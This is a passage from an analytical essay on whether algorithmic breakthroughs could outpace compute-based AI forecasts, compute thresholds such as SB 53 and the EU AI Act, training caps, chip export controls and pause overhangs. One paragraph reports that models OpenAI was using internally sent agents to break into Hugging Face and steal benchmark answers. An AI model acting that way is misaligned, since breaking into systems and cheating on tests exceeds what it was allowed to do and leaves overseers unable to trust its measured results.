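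Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects claim (b) outright. In a May 2025 transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that scaling up language models is "just not going to" produce human-level AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet on them "complete BS". He argues that an AI can't plan well without a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn such models from video and other sensory data. These systems predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot running an early version built by Meta moved objects it had never seen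 before.

LeCun's argument is strongest for the physical world. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), he points to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. His argument is weaker for software, where agents already carry out long tasks that involve planning. He also gives little support to the idea of a sudden breakthrough. He told his audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

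Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. Kahn reports that Hassabis gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade and thinks "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The missing abilities he lists include learning from a few examples, learning continuously and long-term memory.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers can find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. The context doesn't support that reading. Altman was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and the remark appears to come from his February 2026 talk at TreeHacks, a student programming event. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman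 projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) quotes him as saying there that current second-year students would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". He seems to expect a new architecture to bring further gains. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling bets against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

The gain he describes would be large. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer. If algorithms otherwise improve sixfold a year, a second gain of that size would equal a little over three years of progress.

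Amodei and Greg Brockman defend claim (b) most directly. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the debate about text models was settled: "it is going to go to AGI." Amodei still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than seven ingredients. These include compute, the amount and quality of data, how long the model trains, an objective that can keep scaling, and ways to keep the numbers inside the network stable. He gives a 90 percent chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He agrees that models need far more text than people do, but guesses that this doesn't matter. In his view, pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and a finished model learns quickly from the text in its context.

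Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and progress in 2026 supports that view. Whether that progress also supports claim (b) depends on what counts as a known method. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was new to large language models a few years ago, and most people now call it scaling. Sutskever says the line between scaling and new methods becomes ambiguous when somebody finds a whole new way to train models. Claim (b) can never be proved wrong if every successful invention is counted as a known method afterwards.

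### Why compute could still matter

A better algorithm would probably benefit from more compute too. Sutton's lesson suggests this, because the methods that won in the past were those that could use more computation. A company with more chips could then adopt the algorithm and move ahead. If a start-up with a fiftieth of the leader's compute found an algorithm that was 100 times as efficient, it would have twice the leader's effective compute until the leader learned the method. The leader would then be 50 times ahead again. Claim (c) depends on whether the start-up could train transformative AI before the leader catches up.

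Other labs might reproduce a breakthrough soon after learning that it was possible. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Reasoning models are a recent example. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 showed outsiders that the approach worked. But OpenAI had kept the method to itself for more than a year before it released o1. A company that kept a breakthrough secret could have a similar lead.

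A breakthrough would probably also make chips more valuable, because each one could do more useful work. Algorithms have improved severalfold a year since 2024, yet chip sales have grown quickly. Chip prices could fall if the new system needed so little hardware that existing chips met all the demand, which is conceivable if Byrnes is right about gaming cards. But even if prices were high after the breakthrough, that would not have helped anyone predict its date.

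The third reply is that finding the algorithm may itself take large amounts of compute. Sutskever disagrees, pointing out that AlexNet used only two GPUs of its time and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he compares to about two of today's. But he agreed when Patel objected that people recognized the transformer's importance only as they tested it with more compute. A small lab with 50 ideas may therefore be unable to tell which one is the next transformer.

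SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that his rivals divide their research compute among many projects, and that he could prove a different approach without the largest possible run. This is plausible if the effect is large, because an algorithm 100 times as efficient should be easy to recognize in fairly small tests, unless its advantage appears only at scale.

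Altman's remark suggests another way compute could lead to the algorithm. He thinks models are finally smart enough to help look for the new architecture, and METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research fits this. If scaled-up language models find their own successor, claim (b) will be indirectly true, since scaling known methods will have been enough to produce the unknown one. Compute would then be a reasonable guide to when the breakthrough comes, but a poorer guide to who makes it, because a small company can rent the leaders' models, except those the leaders keep to themselves.

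### How forecasts built on compute treat new paradigms

The lifetime anchor is one of several estimates of training compute in Cotra's 2020 forecast. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends the method and uses the same range of training requirements. His median year for AGI is 2043, ten years before Cotra's, mainly because his model allows for higher spending, AI that speeds up research, and heavy use of compute when the systems run.

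Davidson assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling methods within the current paradigm. His median estimate is that training it with 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP, with better algorithms reducing that amount over time. The table applies his figure to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, after six years of algorithmic progress at different rates. The assumed growth in training compute remains fivefold a year.

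| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute of the run (FLOP with 2020 methods) | Further increase needed | Years until a run is large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Davidson's rough figure) | 3.2 × 10^28 | 31 million-fold | 7.5 |
| 2.7 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 1.9 × 10^29 | 5.2 million-fold | 5.9 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^31 | 43,000-fold | 3.1 |

Every row has the same requirement, so the dates differ only because of the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Even without a breakthrough, a compute-based forecast depends heavily on that rate.

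The same arithmetic can include a jump that acts as a multiplier. A jump equal to four years of progress at the sixfold rate, or about 1,300-fold, would cut the further increase needed from 43,000-fold to about 33-fold, and the wait from 3.1 years to about one. The figure of 10^36 would become irrelevant only with a wholly new kind of algorithm whose effect no multiplier could describe.

Davidson's model also estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. This takes less time if AGI needs little compute, because the remaining gap in compute is smaller and developers are still using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can quickly expand it by using more of them. His simulation gives a 10 percent chance that the transition takes 0.8 years or less. In his own estimate,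 he lowered this figure to 0.3 years, partly to allow for kinds of sudden progress that the model can't represent. He also raised the slow end of the range from 12.5 to 20 years because the model leaves out delays in training and using new systems.

A forecaster can do this more explicitly by treating a new paradigm as a separate possibility. Every large training run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out some of the lower estimates of how much compute known methods need, but it rules out very little for an algorithm nobody has found yet. For that algorithm, the forecaster should keep the brain-based estimates and consider how likely somebody is to find it.

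Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40 percent chance within five years through scaling and ordinary progress. Kokotajlo put the chance of a breakthrough at about 8 percent a year, with up to two more years to develop it. To matter within five years it must come in the first three, which has a chance of 22 percent. If half of such breakthroughs led to transformative AI on existing hardware, the second path would add a chance of 11 percent. The two paths together, if they are independent, give

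1 − (0.60 × 0.89) ≈ 0.47

The 40 percent and the one half are invented, and Kokotajlo had superhuman programmers in mind. But if numbers like these are right, compute is still the main guide to the date, and a forecast that leaves out new paradigms is several percentage points too low.

### Whether developers with less compute keep up

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a test of claim (c), because many of them come from companies with fewer chips than the leaders. If only compute and ordinary algorithmic progress mattered, a developer using F times less training compute would match a model after

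years of delay = ln(F) ÷ ln(yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is somewhat more than the estimate from its chip-hours at 25 percent of peak speed. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and reported scores close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which first came out six months earlier and used 3 to 12 times as much compute. At a sixfold yearly gain, the formula predicts a delay of 7 to 17 months, so DeepSeek caught up at least slightly faster than its compute would suggest. This comparison relies on benchmarks, which developers can tune their models for.

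Distillation complicates the result because it works only after someone else has built the stronger model. Fast catch-up may therefore show that compute doesn't keep a capability exclusive for long, but not that the follower could have developed it first.

Comparisons between leading companies avoid most of this problem. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and came out too soon after it for distillation to be a likely explanation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than Grok 4 took. Among companies that can afford very large training runs, the size of a run is a poor guide to who is ahead. Their total compute may be a better guide, since it also includes what they use for experiments.

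These cases come from a period when the leading developers worked on similar models. Sutskever considers compute a big differentiator, especially when everyone works within one paradigm, but even then the ranking by training compute has been unreliable. Catching up by distillation might also be harder after a breakthrough. A rival could train a model on the new system's answers, but if the system's main advantage were the way it learned, the answers would not reveal the algorithm.

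## Compute thresholds, caps and chip controls when algorithms improve

Premise 4 is that limits tied to compute would not constrain AI development in time after a breakthrough. These limits have different purposes. A reporting threshold identifies developers for a government to watch, but doesn't stop them from training models. A hard cap is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. Researchers usually propose caps as part of an international agreement. Export controls on chips restrict a rival country's total computing power, which it needs for experiments and for training and running models.

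### The thresholds in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to those stages. Developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

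*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

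Officials can move the European line much more easily than the Californian one. The Commission can change the threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also apply the same duties to an individual model below the line. An early version of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar power to adjust the definitions, but lawmakers removed it to address opposition, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The legislature therefore has to pass a new law to move the line, and it foresaw that it might need to. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

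### How a cap weakens

Suppose a government caps training runs at C FLOP while algorithms improve by a factor of g a year. After t years, a run at the cap has an effective compute of C × g^t, measured against the methods in use when the cap began. A system that needs effective compute E comes within reach when C × g^t equals E, which happens after

t = ln(E ÷ C) ÷ ln(g) years

Suppose the system needs 10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods, the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The time t until the system can be trained under the cap is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3), or 6.3 years. If a single idea makes training 100 times as efficient on the day the cap takes effect, only a tenfold gap remains, and ordinary progress closes it in 2.1 years.

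A jump of size J removes ln(J) ÷ ln(g) years of protection, so it removes more years when ordinary progress is slower. The table uses the same system and cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the system is within reach | Years left after a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A real cap might last longer than this, because the formula assumes the cap doesn't slow algorithmic progress. Some innovations help only in runs larger than the cap allows, and others, like the transformer, help less in small runs than in large ones. A cap can therefore slow the trend and shrink a jump. Limits on experiments would slow research further, although Barnett's catalogue suggests not dramatically.

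A cap on training compute leaves developers free to use more compute for each answer. Part of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers, and a developer at the cap could keep lengthening answers for as long as it had enough chips.

To restore the original date after a hundredfold jump, the government has to cut the cap by the same factor, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. To keep the system out of reach indefinitely, it also has to lower the cap threefold every year. The next table shows the level of such a cap and how many H100s could complete the largest legal run in 100 days at 25 percent of peak speed.

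| Years after the start | Cap with steady progress (FLOP) | H100s | Cap after a hundredfold jump at the start (FLOP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 46,000 | 10^24 | 460 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 15,000 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,100 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 570 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 6 |

Caps get harder to enforce as the number of chips needed for a training run falls. The world's stock of AI chips, roughly 33 million H100-equivalents, could form about 700 clusters of 46,000. Inspectors could probably find all of those, since clusters of that size need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. But the same stock could also form about 70,000 clusters of 460, or more than 5 million groups of six. A cap can therefore remain formally in place long after anybody can enforce it. Steady algorithmic progress also makes a cap unenforceable, but more than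 four years later than a sudden breakthrough would.

### Why a regulator can follow a trend but not a surprise

A government can deal with steady algorithmic progress by lowering the cap on a schedule. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year and the government reviews the cap annually, the cap is never more than three times too high, and the government can allow for that by starting three times lower. A wrong estimate of the trend also does limited harm. If the government assumed threefold yearly progress and the true rate is sixfold, the cap is twice as high as it should be after a year, and the next review can correct it.

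After an algorithmic jump, officials have to learn about it, check that the gain holds in large runs, and then change the rule. Meanwhile, the developer has commercial reasons to keep its method secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year with reasoning models.

How long they have depends on the gap between the cap and the compute needed to train the dangerous system. In the example, a hundredfold jump on the first day leaves 2.1 years, which is enough for the Commission's procedure and perhaps for a new Californian law. If nobody lowers the cap for two years, ordinary progress reduces the gap from 1,000-fold to about 111-fold, and the same jump then leaves only five weeks. If the jump comes two months after that, the developer can legally start training the dangerous system at once.

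The government could protect itself against a hundredfold jump by setting the cap at 10^24 FLOP from the beginning. But that would forbid any model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and used at least ten times the cap. Few governments would accept that restriction to guard against a breakthrough that might not come. It would be better to lower the cap early and regularly, because a wide gap gives officials time to respond to a surprise as well as to the trend.

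### The Claude models below 10^26

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has already missed some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less compute than that. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as saying that these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN adds that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, so they are comparable with SB 53's count.

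Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. According to a March 2025 note on Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the strongest models may be among them. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who quotes McCandlish, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that several versions of Opus, the next model down, used less. Another estimate, in a comment under *my picture of the present in ai*, is about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more usual 16-bit ones, and SB 53 counts both kinds equally, so a developer's choice of number format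 could put it above or below the threshold.

If those guesses are right, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law doesn't treat its smaller models as frontier models, however capable they are, so Anthropic has no legal duty to publish a transparency report for them, though it publishes similar documents. A less cooperative company with equally efficient methods could release a very capable model without telling the state anything about it.

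According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish also argues that the compute threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, outside the rules. thezvi's *AI #178* describes how models that OpenAI was using internally sent a swarm of agents to break into Hugging Face and steal the answers to a benchmark. The threshold may not be the only reason that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what developers must report. A break-in that injured nobody might fall below that bar even if the model were well above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

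#### The proposal to lower the line

Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

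By the formula for caps, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets 2.1 years of progress at threefold a year, or 1.3 years at sixfold. The 10^26 threshold is older than that, since it appeared in a US executive order in October 2023, a little over three years before McCandlish's statement. To cover models as capable as those a run of 10^26 FLOP could have produced then, the threshold would now have to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP with threefold progress, or 4 × 10^23 with sixfold. Nobody had shown in 2023 that danger begins at 10^26, so lawmakers need not keep the threshold at exactly the same level of capability. But the calculation suggests that a single cut to 10^25 would soon need another.

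The new rule would also miss a breakthrough by a small company. A start-up that trained a transformative system with 10^24 FLOP would be below both compute thresholds, and it might have almost no revenue and a modest research budget. The financial conditions spare small developers from paperwork, which is reasonable as long as only large developers can build dangerous models. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

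Even following the trend has been difficult, because developers treat their training compute as a commercial secret. Outsiders had to estimate it until McCandlish published a rough upper limit for one company. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that Anthropic has not revealed which new algorithms each model uses or how much each one contributed. A regulator that wants to lower its threshold as algorithms improve needs this information, and could require developers to report it in confidence.

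### Whether a threshold needs to be accurate

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They think regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what developers must do about them. Compute suits this role because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also cheap to measure and, in large quantities, hard to hide.

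In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss high-risk models. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and a count of training compute misses the effect of techniques applied when a trained model answers. If governments use thresholds, she would prefer that they update them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

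McCandlish's disclosure supports Hooker's point about fixed numbers. False alarms are tolerable in a filter, since the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing leading models is much worse, and a filter set at 10^26 FLOP has done so. Heim and Koessler's defence still works for a lower line that officials update often, as long as capabilities improve along a trend. It fails for a sudden breakthrough, because the new system could be the most capable in the world and still rank far down the list by compute. A threshold that moves with the field fails for the same reason if it still ranks models by compute.

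The Commission's power to designate individual models is more useful in that case, because officials can act on a model below the threshold as soon as they have evidence of what it can do. But they first need to know about the model, and the threshold no longer helps them find out.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everybody gets better performance from the compute they already have. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread.

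Suppose one developer trains with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^25. If both adopt a method that is ten times more efficient, their runs become equivalent to 10^28 and 10^26 FLOP with the old method, so the larger developer still has 100 times as much effective compute. An innovation whose efficiency gain grows with scale would widen that lead.

The best argument against premise 4 is that if dangerous capabilities appear first at a few companies with huge data centres, a government can concentrate on those companies. It can test their models, learn what is coming and prepare defences before anybody else has the capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore stress that these developers should share information about their models, and that governments should use the time to prepare for wider access.

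The formula for a cap also gives the time a government has to prepare before a smaller developer reaches the larger one's present capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year for both, a developer with a hundredth of the compute reaches that level in ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or 4.2 years. With sixfold annual progress, it takes 2.6 years. If a hundredfold improvement then becomes public, the smaller developer can reach that level in its next training run. The larger one can move further ahead, but the government loses the years it was counting on to prepare for the older capability.

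Secrecy can strengthen or defeat the defence, depending on who has the algorithm. If the larger developer keeps it secret, its lead grows and the warning period doesn't shrink. If the smaller developer finds it first and keeps it secret, it catches up with the larger one, and a regulator who watches only the largest training runs will miss the smaller developer.

Publishing algorithmic advances is a problem for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would make these advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN fears that McCandlish's figures undermine this reasoning, because clusters too small to monitor could soon become dangerous. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of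 2026 save a factor of three, training a model at that level still takes 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's answer is fair for now, but another year of threefold progress would cut this to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 15,000 H100s running for 100 days.

### DeepSeek and the controls on chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to chips, nearly matched the leading American models, and when its models became famous in January 2025, many people concluded that US export controls had failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* summarizes why Amodei disagreed. He argued that the cost of training a model of given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older at a good deal less cost. A fourfold yearly fall would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that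 period, so such a model should have been considerably cheaper even without an unusual breakthrough.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which is about 8 to 11 months before DeepSeek released V3. That gap fits the delay of 7 to 17 months that ordinary progress implied. The six months between the two public releases had made DeepSeek seem to catch up faster than that.

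Amodei's case for chip controls applies the performance effect to countries. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. This was within a factor of two or three of the number that the major American AI companies had. Amodei expected that AI more capable than most people would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Greater efficiency would make each of those chips more valuable, so he considered it more important to keep China from buying them.

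The record since then is mixed. Thezvi judged Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, excellent and slightly better than expected, but in line with the trend. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models in cybersecurity and matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Amodei had estimated DeepSeek's lag at 7 to 10 months. The two figures measure different things, but there is no sign in them that the controls have widened the gap.

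This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation. The controls have also loosened since Amodei defended them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable relative of the H100, to approved customers in China.

A sudden algorithmic breakthrough would weaken the case for chip controls more than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025. Running at 25 percent of an H100's peak speed, they could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If a new algorithm reduced the requirement for transformative AI to 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning, those chips could do about a hundred such training runs in that time. Export controls limit future purchases but can't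 take back chips that a country already has. To prevent training after a breakthrough of that size, the controls would have had to keep almost all AI chips out of the country for years beforehand.

### When one system can become many

Chips are needed to run AI systems as well as train them, and a run-time overhang makes running them more important. On the earlier assumptions, DeepSeek's 50,000 chips could run about 125,000 copies, while a data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents could run 1.75 million. A country with the algorithm and several such data centres would have a far larger AI workforce than a country with the algorithm alone. If transformative AI affects the world mainly through large numbers of copies, chip controls keep much of their value after an algorithmic breakthrough. Second Thoughts says the AI industry has moved from a compute overhang to a compute crunch, which suggests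 that even the leading companies have few chips to spare.

The controls do little about harms that need only a few copies of an AI system. One copy of a system that could design a biological weapon or break into a power grid would fit on hardware that any large company owns. The risk of such harms depends on whether anybody can train the system or obtain its parameters.

A cap on training has the opposite weakness. It can delay the first powerful system, but it does not limit how many copies run once somebody has trained that system within the cap. On the same assumptions, the world's stock of 33 million H100-equivalents could run about 80 million copies. If an algorithmic jump defeats the cap, the government therefore loses control of the first system and the number of copies at the same time. It would need separate limits on the use of chips, and few proposed caps would be worth much without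 them.

Reports can arrive too late. SB 53 allows 15 days for most of them, but somebody with access to enough data centres could start a hundred thousand copies of a model within days. A panel advising California recommended in November 2026 that the state shorten the deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists another of the proposals, the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Neither proposal depends on predicting how much compute the next dangerous model will need, so both would be as useful after an algorithmic jump as before it, provided the law covers the developer.

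Governments can act quickly, though not necessarily with good judgement. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. thezvi's *AI #173* reports that this shut both down and that they were still unavailable seven days later. thezvi thought the reason for the controls was poor, because older models easily identified the weaknesses that Fable had found in a demonstration.

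It was possible because customers reached the models through a company that the government could order to stop. If a start-up abroad had trained an equally capable system on a few hundred chips and published its parameters, the White House would have had no such company to order. Officials can keep up with smooth progress by lowering a threshold or cap every year. After a sudden jump, governments would have to rely on controlling the large data centres where most copies run, and on finding out about the new system before its parameters spread.

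## Whether a pause builds up an overhang

One objection to halting large training runs is that AI capabilities would leap when the halt ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, creating unused room for larger training runs, or a pause overhang. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise very fast until they return to their earlier trend.

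The argument assumes that chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, and that researchers keep having ideas. It also assumes that developers are allowed to use all of these chips and ideas at once when the pause ends. Finally, it assumes that a sudden leap in capability is more dangerous than a gradual climb to the same level. AI Impacts explains that a leap would give safety researchers less time to work with leading models and society less time to get used to each level of capability.

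### Altman's argument for short timelines

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He thought AGI would be safest if it came early and takeoff, the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, was slow. He expected an early AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and to make it easier for companies to coordinate. Sandberg had predicted in 2010 that AI would arrive gradually if it came early, and Altman's version makes that a reason to prefer an early arrival.

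Some people concluded that it is safest to use the available compute right away, because if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast copies. This conclusion also assumes that time spent later with more capable models is worth more than the time lost now. Altman gave a reason to believe this when he argued that a slow takeoff would let researchers work out safety by experimenting on real systems.

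Altman's text is more cautious than the sentence people quote from it. He also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to limit how fast they increase training compute, and that slowing down at critical moments will probably be important. A commenter under a forum copy of the text suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do. The commenter also thought that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which makes coordination harder.

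### A three-year pause in numbers

Suppose the compute available to one training run grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. The first run after a three-year pause could then use about 16 times (2.5^3) as much compute as the last run before it.

Suppose one system needs four times today's compute and another needs 16 times. Without a pause, developers could train the first after a year and a half and the second after three years. With the pause, both become possible after three years. The pause delays only the weaker system, by a year and a half, so nobody has time to learn from it before the stronger one becomes possible. Even so, a participant in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion of the AI Impacts post, points out that a pause never makes AI more capable on a given date than it would otherwise have been.

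Algorithmic progress during a pause makes the jump in effective compute afterward larger. If algorithms improve threefold a year throughout the pause, effective compute can rise 422-fold when it ends. But a ban on large training runs would probably slow research too, because some ideas can only be shown to work at scale. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the rise would be 125-fold, which would leave developers behind the no-pause trend by a factor of 3.4, or about seven months of combined progress in chips and algorithms.

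A short pause in training alone might gain almost no time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a model's estimate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is not based on experience, and a three-year ban would interfere with research much more than a six-week delay.

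#### If fewer chips arrive

The factor of 16 depends on chip sales growing as they would have without a pause. The next table starts from the mid-2026 stock of about 33 million H100-equivalents and sales of about 7 million a quarter. It assumes that the largest possible run grows in proportion to the stock, that no chips wear out, and that compute returns to growing 2.5-fold a year as soon as the pause ends.

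| Chip sales during a three-year pause | Growth in the largest possible run | Delay to a system that needs 16 times today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 16-fold | none |
| Stay at the mid-2026 level | 3.6-fold | 1.6 years |
| Fall by half at once | 2.3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Stop | none | 3 years |

Most of the overhang would disappear if chip sales merely stopped growing. Developers could then use less than a quarter of the room in the first row, and the stronger system would be delayed by more than half the length of the pause. But even if sales fell by half, the stock of chips would more than double, because chip companies would keep adding to it.

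The last row describes a pause that also covers hardware. It adds no room for larger training runs beyond what already existed, but it costs much more because people also want chips for running existing models.

#### If governments lift the limits in steps

A government can also prevent a leap by raising the limit on training runs gradually when the pause ends. Suppose chip sales have grown throughout the pause, so that a run 16 times larger than the legal limit is possible, and the government then lets the limit grow fivefold a year. If the chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the limit gains on it by a factor of two each year and catches up after about four years. The training compute of leading language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it would grow no faster after the pause than it already has.

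Keeping to such a schedule requires the same political control that made the pause possible. If the pause ends because a country breaks an agreement or a war starts, every developer will want to use all its chips immediately. The size of the leap may therefore depend more on how the pause ends than on how long it lasts.

### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. Its researcher went through several hundred graphs from the 21 case studies in the group's investigation of discontinuous progress and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, which mostly cover the cost and production of a technology over time. To count as an overhang, an example had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth that came from better inputs. Inputs are the things a technology depends on, such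 as engines for cars or chips for AI.

The closest match was the land speed record. The record rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and engineers developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress paused again. Few people spent much money on these cars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and the rise would have been smoother.

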